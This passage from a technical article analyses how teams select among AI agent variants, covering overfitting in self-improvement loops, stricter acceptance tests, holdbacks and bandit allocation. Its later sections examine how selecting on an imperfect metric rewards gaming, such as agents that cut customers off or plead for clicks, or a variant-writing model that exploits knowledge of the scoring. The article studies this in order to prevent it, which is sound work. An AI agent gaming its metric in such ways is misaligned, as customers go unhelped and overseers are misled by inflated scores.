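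Drawing a new selection set every round removes lock-in. Hu and Tang tried this in one exploratory setting with three runs. Compared with loops that reused one set, these loops accepted more changes (33 versus 16), but a larger share were harmful (39% versus 25%) and the final true gain was smaller (14.4 points versus 21.3). Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but an incumbent with a luckily high score may help when most proposals are harmful, because every proposal has to beat that score.

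### Whether stricter acceptance rules help

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) replaces the rule of keeping a variant if its score went up with a betting test of the kind described earlier. The incumbent and the new variant attempt the same tasks, and the test ignores tasks on which both succeed or both fail. The test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 each time only the new variant succeeds and by 0.5 each time only the incumbent does. It accepts the variant when the stake reaches 20.

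Shawn tested PACE on small Qwen models with a reused set of 40 problems and checked each accepted change on 120 others. When no large improvement was available, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run on math problems, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain in that check. Under this rule, the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one change per run, and accuracy stayed about the same. In another experiment, Shawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would bring a large gain. PACE removed it and accepted nothing else, while the usual rule also accepted useless changes.

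An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did equally well in the planted experiment, so the benefit came mainly from requiring evidence at all. PACE's 5% limit applies to each variant separately, not to the whole run. The loss of accuracy under the usual rule is also uncertain, because Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones.

More importantly, stricter rules did not improve whole runs in Hu and Tang's study. They compared the usual rule with three alternatives, using 16 selection items:

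- A paired significance test at the 5% level gained 7.4 points less on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 less with the larger one.
- A rule that picked the best version on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower on average across the four settings.
- A Bayesian threshold, calibrated on earlier runs of the same model and task, ended 2.1 points lower.

The last two differences are not statistically significant, but neither rule shows any sign of the benefit the researchers expected. The Bayesian rule did beat the usual rule for single decisions on fresh data, by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it accepted changes in 8% of cases instead of 44%.

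The size of the available improvements probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Removing Shawn's planted instruction raised accuracy by 57 to 74 points, a gain large enough to detect easily with only 40 problems. Hu and Tang's loops improved more gradually on TREC, and 16 items are rarely enough to show that a single step helped. In eight runs of the smaller model, the significance test accepted only two changes, while the usual rule accepted 22, four of them harmful.

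Sun and colleagues combine a strict test with the restricted feedback of the Ladder. Their method, REUSE, tells the search only which variant it accepted, if any. It then divides the permitted error probability among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. With K variants per round, a comparison in round t after p earlier acceptances gets

error limit = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

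Here C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways p acceptances can fall within the earlier rounds. With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change in the run is a real improvement.

This guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose a team tests four variants per round on 1,000 tasks, and a new variant and the incumbent have different outcomes on 20% of them. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest gain REUSE can reliably detect is about 5 points in the first round and about 10 points by round 20, after three acceptances. With 10,000 tasks, it would be about 3 points at round 20.

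In the researchers' own experiment, a language model spent 200 rounds adjusting a program that classified land by type of forest cover, with evaluation sets of 2,000 to 10,000 examples. None of the changes accepted under REUSE were false, compared with up to 20.7% under other acceptance rules, and its final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best alternative. The method is therefore practical for teams with thousands of test cases, but with a few dozen it would accept almost nothing.

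### Auditing the reported gain

A team that keeps the usual acceptance rule can still measure its gain on separate items. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This audit took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 selection items uses to compare versions. The loops' own estimates of the gain were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points.

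An error of 5.7 points is still almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 in those runs. The error falls to 4.4 points with 128 audit items, and measuring gains of a few points takes several hundred items. Shrinking the estimate of each accepted gain requires no extra evaluations and removed most of the average bias, but it left a typical error of 10.7 points because it cannot correct for the luck that all versions share on a reused set. An audit set stays valid only while nobody uses its results to choose variants.

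Another useful check is to measure how much an unchanged system appears to improve. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that train on their own answers, and put an untrained copy through the same evaluation. Judged on one answer to each of 200 math problems, the untrained model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine between two evaluations. Most of these changes arose because the server processed many requests at once. Sending them one at a time reduced the number of changed results from 16 to 4.

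Running this check only once can mislead. Xu and colleagues first counted a problem as newly solved if the model had failed it in all 128 earlier attempts and then succeeded at least once. By this measure, the untrained model appeared to have newly solved 7 of 25 problems when compared with itself. Requiring two successes reduced the number to zero in that comparison, but the false-positive rate across 110 such comparisons was still 5.8%. The study concerns changes to a model's weights, but a team choosing agent configurations can apply the same check by entering its current configuration several times under different names.

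Results also vary from one run of the loop to the next. In Hu and Tang's eight runs of the smaller model on TREC with 16 items, the true gain had a standard deviation of about 8 points, although only the random seed differed. Researchers seldom measure this variation. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving and found that 60% reported results on tasks not used for selection, but only 22% did so for two or more complete runs of the loop. A language model did most of the classification. In a random sample that people classified, the shares were 45% and 14%.

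### Evolved harnesses on new tasks

Wang and colleagues tested whether an evolved harness also works on tasks not used to evolve it. They divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, into 45 for evolving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. With the evolved harness, three models solved an average of 63.2% of the final test tasks, the same as with the starting harness. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

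The researchers' conclusion that harness evolution is prone to severe overfitting is stronger than these figures support. With 34 tasks and two runs per task, one additional success raises the success rate by about 1.5 points, so the test could easily miss a real gain of a few points. Even when the researchers evolved and tested the harness on all 89 tasks, its success rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little improvement to lose. At least one attempt succeeded on 79.0% of tasks over five rounds of evolution, compared with 82.0% over five attempts with the unchanged starting harness. Much of the apparent progress in such a search may come from trying each task several times.

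The result was very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. Here the agent could revise its harness separately for each game while playing. For example, it wrote tools to compare successive frames and track the routes it had explored. The average score, which compares the agent's efficiency with a human's, rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The comparison agents had the same budget of actions and could revise their approach but not their harness.

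These gains don't contradict the Terminal-Bench result, because each harness only had to work on the game the agent built it for. Adapting to one task is overfitting if the team wants a harness for new tasks, but it is the goal if the same task will come back. A general support agent is closer to the first case, and an agent that a company runs on one stable internal process is closer to the second.

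Changes to a harness can also carry over to new tasks. In *SelfSearch*, Yang, Kong and Jo (2026) let agents rewrite their own code using only the records of earlier rewriting sessions, with no benchmark scores. Each search produced two final agents, and the researchers evaluated both instead of choosing one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the starting agent scored 43.8% with a GPT model, and the two final agents scored 55.1% and 44.9%. With a DeepSeek model, the starting agent scored 65.2%, and the final agents scored 73.0% and 71.9%. All 89 tasks were new to these agents, so selection can't have inflated the scores. However, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the starting agent on the GPT model had more room for improvement than Wang and colleagues' harness.

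Yang and colleagues also ran two searches guided by scores on ten coding tasks, then compared all the agents on 110 other tasks. The differences were at most six tasks, too few to show that searching without scores works better.

### From fixed test items to live traffic

None of these experiments used live traffic. In an A/B test, each round brings new conversations, so a variant can't score well by fitting the previous round's conversations. The incumbent also gets a new score, which removes the luck it had when it won. The large inflation Hu and Tang found on 16 reused items therefore does not carry over directly to a series of live tests.

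Overfitting does carry over to the offline filter that many teams use before a live test. T-Tech's search over 50 prompts on 100 conversations is one such filter, as is any fixed set of simulated customers. Overfitting to the filter wastes live traffic on variants no better than the incumbent, but the team may notice this during the live test.

Testing on fresh data each round doesn't prevent an agent from gradually getting worse. Suppose every proposed variant is 1 point worse than the incumbent, and each round tests the variant and the incumbent on 1,000 new conversations apiece. The variant will score higher 32% of the time, by an average of 1.4 points when it does. After ten rounds, a team that always keeps the higher scorer will on average have reported 4.6 points of total gains while its agent became 3.2 points worse. Hu and Tang prove more generally that if all proposals are equally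 harmful, the agent gets steadily worse on fresh data while every accepted change appears to help.

The live equivalent of an audit set is a small group of randomly chosen users who stay on an old configuration, say the one from the start of the year. Comparing them with users of the incumbent shows the combined effect of all the changes since then, including any interactions between them. The comparison works as an audit only if the team doesn't use it to choose variants. As with a single launch, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9,600 conversations in each group. Users on the old configuration also miss any real improvements.

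A fixed test set also becomes less representative as the mix of users changes. Even REUSE guarantees improvement only for the population the team drew its tasks from. A support team that tests on last winter's conversations may keep improving answers to questions that customers no longer ask. Adding recent conversations helps, but the team then has to score the incumbent again.

Agents that learn while in use raise a further problem. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods by which a web-browsing agent writes notes after each task and consults them later. In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more between identical runs with notes than without. One method raised the success rate by 1.5 points when tasks came in the benchmark's usual order, roughly from easy to hard, a gain that was not statistically significant. When the tasks were shuffled,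 the same method's rate was 4.5 points below that of an agent without notes. Some notes recommended actions the agent could not perform, such as calling a programming interface from a browser.

Live requests come in no helpful order, so the shuffled result is more relevant to production, although it comes from only two methods and mainly one model, GPT-5-mini. It also affects how to A/B test such agents. If all conversations in one arm feed the same memory, a few misleading early notes can lower the whole arm's results, and more traffic doesn't average this out. A team would have to run several copies of the variant, each with its own memory, and compare their results.

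## How many variants to try and how much traffic to give them

### Splitting a fixed budget equally

A team's traffic is limited, so every variant it adds to a test leaves fewer conversations for the others. Suppose the team splits 20,000 conversations equally among K variants and keeps the top scorer. The true scores again average 60% with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each variant handles 20,000/K conversations, so its noise variance, in squared points, is

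e² = 2,400 / (20,000/K) = 0.12 × K

The earlier formulas for the winner's lead then become

real lead = κ(K) / √(1 + 0.12 × K)

inflation = 0.12 × K × real lead

| Variants | Conversations each | Measured lead | Real lead | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,000 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2.3 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 3.4 | 1.01 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 400 | 6.0 | 0.85 | 5.1 |

Going from 5 to 50 variants quadruples the measured lead but slightly lowers the real lead. Testing more variants gives the team more chances to find a good agent but makes each score noisier, and these effects nearly cancel out here. A manager who judges the team by its reported gains would prefer 50 variants, although 5 would give a slightly better agent.

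The real lead is largest with about 12 variants, but any number from 7 to 20 gives about 1.0 point, so the team doesn't need to know the exact optimum. With 200,000 conversations, the best number rises to about 45 and the real lead to 1.8 points. The table leaves out the incumbent, which also needs traffic if the team wants to measure the gain over it.

### Screening first and confirming later

The team can also test in stages. Deng, Li and Guo (2014), in *Statistical Inference in Two-Stage Online Controlled Experiments with Treatment Selection and Validation*, describe a design that was already common at Microsoft's search engine Bing:

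1. Run all candidates and the incumbent at the same time. There are usually two to five candidates and sometimes ten. If there are more, offline tests reduce the number first.
2. Pick the candidate with the highest score.
3. Randomly assign users again, this time only to the winner and the incumbent.
4. Use the second test to decide whether to launch and to estimate the gain.

Suppose the team uses half of its 20,000 conversations to screen 20 variants and splits the rest between the winner and the incumbent. The winner leads the average variant by 4.5 points in screening, but only 0.8 points of that lead are real. The second test measures the winner's gain over the incumbent without selection bias, with a standard error of 1.0 point. If the team used all 20,000 conversations for screening, the winner's real lead would be 0.2 points larger, but the team would have no unbiased estimate of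 its gain.

Ignoring the screening data in the final analysis wastes information, so Deng, Li and Guo test a weighted average of the winner's gains in both stages. They set the threshold by simulating the whole procedure many times with variants that have no effect. Because each simulation also picks the best of several candidates, the threshold accounts for the selection. In one of their examples, with ten equally effective variants, this test had 81% power, compared with about 68% for a test of the second-stage data alone. To estimate the size of the gain, the team first has to correct the screening result for selection bias.

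The same users can be in both stages if the second random assignment is independent of the first. Deng, Li and Guo show that this overlap barely changes the results unless a variant's effect differs greatly between users. But they also saw cases where the first test influenced users for weeks or months. For example, a customer who got a bad answer from a weak variant may ask for a human sooner the next time.

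A team that cares more about finding a good variant than about measuring its gain can keep several finalists. Suppose it screens 20 variants with 500 conversations each, gives the best five another 2,000 each, and picks the one with the highest score over all 2,500. The winner's real lead is then about 1.2 points, and the inflation is also about 1.2. Splitting the same traffic equally among all 20 variants would give a real lead of 1.0 and inflation of 2.4.

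### Successive elimination and best-arm identification

Statisticians call this kind of search best-arm identification. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. In best-arm identification, the only goal is to end up knowing which arm is best.

One method is successive halving, which Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, apply to tuning machine learning models. With 16 variants and 20,000 conversations, it works like this:

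1. Divide the conversations into four rounds of 5,000, because halving 16 variants four times leaves one.
2. In the first round, give each of the 16 variants 312 conversations and drop the eight with the lowest averages.
3. Give the remaining eight 625 conversations each and drop the worst four.
4. Continue with 1,250 conversations for each of four variants and 2,500 for each of two, and keep the better one.

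By the end, the two finalists have each handled about 4,700 conversations, compared with 1,250 in an equal split. A related method, successive rejects, drops only one variant per round. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) tested a revised version that did better on many problems but not all.

Successive elimination has no fixed schedule for dropping variants. In the version that Hua and colleagues built for agents, all remaining variants handle another batch of tasks in each round. The program then drops every variant whose confidence interval lies entirely below another variant's. If the variants are about equally good, it drops few of them and saves little.

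Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2025), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, use a method called UCB-E, which chooses one variant at a time. It always tests the variant with the highest value of

average score + √(a / number of evaluations so far)

where a is a constant. A variant therefore gets more evaluations if it has done well or if the program has rarely tested it. The number of evaluations needed to rule out a variant is inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the best. A variant 4 points behind needs a quarter as many as one 2 points behind.

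UCB-E and a variation of it found the best candidate in pools of 103 to 205 models or prompts with 5% to 15% of the usual evaluations. Splitting the evaluations equally among candidates required at least 90% on some datasets. Hua and colleagues applied UCB-E to the 81 model combinations mentioned earlier. With a fifth of the evaluations, it picked combinations that averaged 73.5% accuracy, compared with 74.3% for the best combination.

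We should not expect such savings when a team compares rewordings of a prompt. The 81 combinations ranged from 26% to 74%, so the program could rule out many of them after a few questions. Zhou and colleagues also found larger savings when the best candidates were further apart.

These studies measure how well a method finds the candidate that would win a full evaluation, but the full evaluation is itself a sample. The full evaluation of the 81 combinations used only 199 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points and the winning score of 74.3% is probably inflated. The search finds this winner with fewer evaluations but doesn't correct the winner's score.

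*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) uses results from tested pairs of models and questions to predict the untested ones. Its estimates remain unbiased, and it needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) accounts for some configurations costing more to test than others, and helps decide when to stop testing. Agent costs vary widely. In one of Hua and colleagues' benchmarks, two models had the same accuracy but one cost 32 times as much.

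### Why adaptive allocation biases the averages

When early results determine how much traffic a variant gets, its average score becomes biased. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. Two variants, A and B, each handle one conversation, and a third conversation goes to the one that did better, or to A if they tie. If both have a true score of 60%, A's expected average is 52.8% and B's is 55.2%.

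Both averages are too low because a variant that starts badly gets fewer conversations to correct its average than one that starts well. If A fails and B succeeds, A gets no more conversations and its average stays at zero. If A succeeds, it gets another conversation, which tends to pull its average back down towards 60%. The bias is largest in tiny samples, but Nie and colleagues still found that the averages of the weaker options were too low in simulations with 500 observations.

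Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the bias of any single variant:

bias = −Cov(average score, number of conversations) / expected number of conversations

If variants with high averages get more conversations, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. But stopping at a high point and picking the top scorer both bias the average upward. Shin and colleagues show that the total bias can be positive or negative, and that for one common bandit algorithm the chosen option's average is too high. So a team can't rely on the biases to cancel out. According to *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026), these biases also distort the usual confidence intervals.

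If the incumbent has bad luck early and loses traffic as a result, its average stays too low and the winner's gain looks too large. Giving the incumbent a fixed share of the traffic prevents this. The team should then test the winner on new conversations, as after any other selection.

Changes in traffic can cause a larger error. Suppose A and B are equally good and 1,000 customers write each week. Both variants resolve 60% of conversations in the first week and 64% in the second, when the questions are easier. They split the first week's traffic equally, but A happens to be slightly ahead and gets 90% of the second week's traffic. A's overall rate is then 62.6% and B's is 60.7%, although they never differed. To avoid this, the team can compare the variants within each week and average the differences. Successive halving is less affected because the remaining variants always run side by side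 with equal traffic.

### Holdbacks

A holdback is a group of randomly chosen users who keep the old agent after everyone else has switched to the new one. It can show the combined effect of many launches, as well as effects that are too slow to appear during a launch test.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analyzed about 1,500 Bing experiments in *A/B Testing*. The experiments lasted 11 days on average. Engineers considered long-run engagement more important, but they based most launch decisions on short-run metrics because long-run engagement is hard to measure precisely. The standard error of one long-run metric was more than five times that of the main short-run metric, so measuring it as precisely would take about 30 times as much data.

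Many customers contact support only once during a short test, so a support team can't see whether they use the agent the next time they need help or stop being customers. A holdback that runs for several months can show this, as well as whether a gain lasts once customers are used to the new agent.

If the holdback shows a smaller gain than the launch test, the original estimate may have been inflated or the effect may have faded. Timing helps distinguish the two, because the gain would be smaller from the first week of the holdback if the estimate was inflated, but would start near the estimate and then decline if the effect faded.

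Holdbacks can be fairly small because nearly all other users have the new agent, so almost all the noise comes from the holdback. About 4,800 held-back conversations are enough to detect a 2-point difference with 80% power, half of what each group needs in an equal split. If the new agent is 2 points better, the holdback leaves about 96 more conversations unresolved.

The team has to choose these users before the launch, because people who have already used the new agent may behave differently when they go back to the old one. The old agent also has to stay available, because the comparison ends if the provider withdraws its model.

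### When a few variants are far better than the rest

The budget table assumes that true scores are normally distributed, which makes very large improvements extremely rare. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that if instead a few ideas account for most of the gains, a company should test many ideas with small samples rather than a few with large ones.

Their model describes a company that divides a fixed number of users among tests of many ideas and launches every idea that it expects to help. The chance that an idea's effect exceeds x is roughly proportional to x^(−α) for large x, so a smaller α means fatter tails. If the average idea is harmful, the dividing line is α = 3. The 2018 draft explains this with a rough calculation:

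1. A test with n users can reliably detect effects larger than some multiple of 1/√n.
2. The total value of all effects above a threshold c is proportional to c^(−(α − 1)).
3. The value of the test is therefore proportional to n^((α − 1)/2).

With α = 2, the value of a test grows in proportion to √n, so four tests with a quarter of the users each are together worth twice as much as one large test. With α above 3, this rough calculation would make the value grow faster than n, which favors larger tests.

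Normal distributions have thinner tails than any of these. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) derives an exact formula for the value of a test when variant quality is normally distributed. Suppose a team knows the incumbent's true score, and the variants' true scores average 1 point lower, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Testing one variant on 4,000 conversations has an expected value of 0.039 points. Testing four variants on 1,000 conversations each has a total expected value of 0.028 points, because small tests rarely provide enough evidence to overcome the expectation that a change is harmful.

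At Bing, Azevedo and colleagues estimated an α of about 1.15 for the main short-run metric. They calculated that a test with 1 million users would provide 75% of the value of one with 20 million, and that testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would increase the gains by about 18%, assuming the additional ideas were as good as those already tested. For the two long-run metrics, α was about 4, which favors large tests. They warn against applying their results to smaller or newer products.

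Choosing an agent also differs from the model because a team usually deploys only one variant, while a company can launch many product changes. The dividing line of 3 therefore doesn't apply exactly, but rare large improvements still favor testing more variants. Suppose one variant in 20 is 10 points better than the others, which are all equally good. With 20,000 conversations in total, the expected real gain is 2.3 points for 5 variants, 4.0 for 10, 6.4 for 20 and about 9 for 50. With 50 variants, each gets only 400 conversations, but an improvement this large usually still stands out, and a second test with about 400 conversations per variant has 80% power to confirm it.

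A new tool or model is more likely than a prompt edit to bring a gain this large. It may therefore make sense to try many new tools and models in small tests, and to test prompt edits only when there is enough traffic to measure small gains.

A team can use past tests to estimate how common large improvements are, but technical errors can make extreme results look more common than they are. Azevedo and colleagues removed experiments with signs of such errors because a few false outliers would have distorted the estimate.

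## Why selecting on an imperfect metric can favour gaming

The corrections discussed so far adjust for luck to estimate a variant's true score. But a variant can have a high true score without doing the job well, as Intercom's delayed replies showed. Here, gaming means any part of the true score that doesn't reflect the target value, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Value, gaming and luck in the winner's score

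Suppose a support team wants its agent to solve customers' problems, but its metric also counts some customers who gave up and left. A variant's measured resolution rate is then

measured score = value + gaming + noise

Value is the share of conversations in which the agent solved the problem, and gaming is the net share that the metric wrongly counts as solved. Take 20 variants with 1,000 conversations each, so that the noise has a variance of 2.4. Let value and gaming vary independently between variants, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. If all three parts are normally distributed, the winner's expected lead over the average variant in any one part is

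lead in a part = κ(K) × Cov(part, measured score) / standard deviation of measured scores

Selection therefore raises each part in proportion to its covariance with the score. For independent parts, that covariance is simply the part's own variance. The measured scores have a variance of 1 + 1 + 2.4 = 4.4 and a standard deviation of 2.1, so the winner's lead consists of

- value: 1.87 × 1 / 2.1 = 0.9 points
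- gaming: 1.87 × 1 / 2.1 = 0.9 points
- luck: 1.87 × 2.4 / 2.1 = 2.1 points

Less than a quarter of the measured 3.9-point lead is real improvement. Without gaming, the formula reduces to the earlier one for noise alone.

### Why more data and fresh tests do not expose gaming

With a hundred times as much data, the winner's lead consists of 1.3 points of value, 1.3 points of gaming and almost no luck. The extra data gives the team a better agent, but it strengthens selection for gaming as much as selection for value.

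A fresh test on the same metric can't reveal the gaming either. If the team retests the winner of the smaller experiment, the winner will score about 1.8 points above the average variant. Half of that lead comes from gaming, even though the retest has removed the luck. Shrinkage and the other corrections have the same limit because they all estimate the true score on the metric, which includes the gaming.

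*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a similar problem with predictive models. Researchers have used such models to predict which refugees will find work in which cities, choose the most promising assignment, and then estimate its benefit. In a simulation where no assignment could beat a random one, this method still produced estimated gains of about 60%. Using separate data for the choice and the evaluation doesn't solve the problem, because two models can share the same systematic errors. In an A/B test, the average score is an unbiased estimate of the metric, so the systematic error lies in the metric, and a second test with the same metric has the same error.

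No amount of data on the metric can separate value from gaming. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for panels of language models that grade answers. If we add any amount to a candidate's value and subtract the same amount from its error, all its scores stay the same. To tell value from gaming, a team needs an outside measure, such as expert checks of whether the agent solved the problem.

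Expert grades are noisy too, and a team can easily mistake that noise for variation in gaming. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two independent outside measures, preferably of different kinds. The team subtracts each measure from the variants' scores and calculates the covariance between the two sets of differences. On average, the measures' errors drop out, leaving only the variance from gaming and sampling noise.

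Adding automatic graders helps less when they make the same mistakes. In an example by Arbuzov with 20 equally good candidates, going from one grader to ten reduces the overstatement in the winner's score by 68% if the graders' biases are unrelated, but by 49% if the biases have a correlation of 0.9. Even an unlimited number of graders with that correlation would reduce it by only 58%. Graders can also agree because they all make the same mistake, so their agreement is not reassuring.

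### When selection lowers the target value

If gaming and value are independent, selection raises both. Value falls if the variants that game more are also sufficiently worse, so that value and the measured score are negatively correlated. This happens when

correlation of value and gaming < −(standard deviation of value / standard deviation of gaming)

Since a correlation can't be lower than −1, gaming also has to vary more than value. Suppose some variants close conversations abruptly, so that more customers give up silently and fewer get their problems solved. If gaming has a standard deviation of 2 points, value has a standard deviation of 1 point, and their correlation is −0.8, the covariance of value with the measured score is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The table shows the winner's average lead, in points, over the average variant in both examples.

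| Value and gaming | Conversations per variant | Value | Gaming | Luck | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Independent | 100,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Negatively correlated | 1,000 | −0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Negatively correlated | 100,000 | −0.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the larger sample makes the outcome worse. The team sees a precise, reproducible lead of 2.5 points, but the winner solves fewer problems than the average variant.

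Online retailers and media companies know this danger from click-bait. People who click more may also buy more, but a misleading headline can raise clicks and lower purchases. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) used 262 past experiments at the online retailer Zalando to test whether 69 fast metrics track a long-term one. It split each experiment's customers into random halves and compared the effect on the fast metric in one half with the effect on the long-term metric in the other, so that chance differences between customers could not create false agreement.

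At Zalando, fast metrics that were closely related to the long-term metric across customers also tended to respond to product changes in the same way as that metric (rank correlation 0.65), so the click-bait pattern was not typical there. However, only about a tenth of the variance in the long-term metric's measured effects was real, and the rest was noise. An automatic search for high scores would also probably find more loopholes than ordinary product experiments do.

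### Four premises and their objections

Some people make a stronger claim, that repeated selection gradually fills an agent with gaming. The argument has four premises:

1. Variants differ in how much they game the metric.
2. Gaming raises the metric.
3. New variants inherit gaming from the variant they are based on.
4. Gaming is easier to find than real improvement.

Variants may not differ in gaming. If 10% of customers give up silently whichever variant they talk to, the metric is wrong by the same amount for every variant, and Arbuzov points out that such an error can't change the winner. Two wordings of the same prompt may well be this similar, but they may also be equally good. The risk of favouring gaming depends on how much gaming varies between variants compared with value. Intercom's delay shows that one setting can shift the metric without improving any answers.

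Successful gaming raises the metric by definition, but many attempts may fail. For example, a customer whom the agent brushes off may complain or ask for a human, so the conversation counts as unresolved. A metric that also counts repeat contacts, which T-Tech tracks separately, would catch more brush-offs. Fewer tricks work on a better metric, but selection still favors configurations that use the remaining ones.

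A winner's luck disappears on new data, but its gaming can pass to the next round along with its prompt and tools. Little of the gaming may carry over, though, since a new model or a rewritten prompt can remove a trick. Suppose each round adds 0.9 points of value and 0.9 points of gaming, and new variants keep all of the incumbent's value but only half of its gaming. Gaming then levels off at 1.8 points while value keeps rising. If variants keep all of both, ten rounds add about 9 points of each, provided that improvements don't get harder to find.

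The claim that gaming is easier to find has the least direct support. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a simple score can't capture everything people want. Behaviors as different as a valid proof and a convincing fake therefore get the same score, and the fake takes less work. They call this the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often a search finds gaming before real improvement.

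People who write new variants are usually trying to improve the agent, so their proposals may differ more in value than in gaming. If value had a standard deviation of 2 points and gaming 1 point, the winner would gain 2.7 points of value and 0.7 of gaming. The balance may shift toward gaming as the agent gets better, because real improvements become harder to find while the loopholes in the metric remain.

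### Goodhart's law and its four forms

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms, which often occur together.

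Regressional Goodhart happens because the metric is imperfectly correlated with the goal. As with the winner's curse, the top scorers are worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It suggests that this form of Goodhart is the easiest to deal with because Bayesian methods can correct for it.

Gaming is harder to correct for than luck. In the first example, a team that subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the scores gets a reliability of 2/4.4, or 45%, and shrinks the winner's lead to 1.8 points. To estimate the lead in value, the team should multiply by 1/4.4, or 23%, but it can't find that factor without an outside measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that regressional Goodhart is just unavoidable error and not what the law is about. Value does still rise in this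 case, but less than the metric.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to extreme cases in which the usual relationship between the metric and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that may read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. In customer support, if every variant needs six to ten messages, shorter conversations may be a sign of better answers. But a variant that ends every conversation after two messages may be cutting people off. The team can't learn this from its past data, which contains no such variant.

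Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the metric without changing progress toward the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades. Customers who click a "that helped" button have usually solved their problem. But if an engineer instructs the agent to plead for clicks, it gets more of them without solving more problems. Selecting configurations by click rate doesn't create this instruction, but it favours configurations that include it.

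Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it. For AI agents, the other party could be a vendor or an engineer whose bonus depends on the metric. It could also be a language model that writes new variants and has information about how the team will score them.

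### Rare loopholes and heavy-tailed errors

The normal distributions assumed so far make very large amounts of gaming extremely rare. Suppose instead that one of the 20 variants has a loophole that adds 10 points to its metric and the others don't game at all, while value still has a standard deviation of 1 point. The variant with the loophole almost always wins, but on average it is no better than the others. Without the loophole, the team would have gained 1.0 point of value.

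Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. Suppose that each candidate's score is its value plus an independent error, and that only candidates above a threshold are accepted. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. The outcome depends on the tail of the error:

- If the error is heavy-tailed and value has a sufficiently thinner tail, raising the threshold eventually brings no benefit. The accepted candidates are on average no better than the rest, because nearly all extremely high scores come from extreme errors.
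- If the error has a thin enough tail, as a normal distribution does, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted candidates keeps rising with the threshold.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing the metric is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and metric.

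These results complicate the earlier case for running many small tests when a few variants are far better than the rest, because such tests find rare loopholes as easily as rare breakthroughs. If one variant in 100 gains 10 points from a breakthrough and two in 100 gain 10 points from a loophole, two thirds of these large gains come from gaming. A team that sees an unusually large gain should read some of the variant's conversations before launching it.

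There is little evidence on how heavy these tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to predict how much people will like a text. Scores for ordinary text written by a language model were roughly normally distributed, which suggests thin-tailed errors. The study did not cover production metrics. A resolution rate counts each conversation as either 0 or 1, so a few extreme conversations can't dominate it the way they could dominate revenue per conversation. But a loophole that affects many conversations can still inflate a variant's resolution rate.

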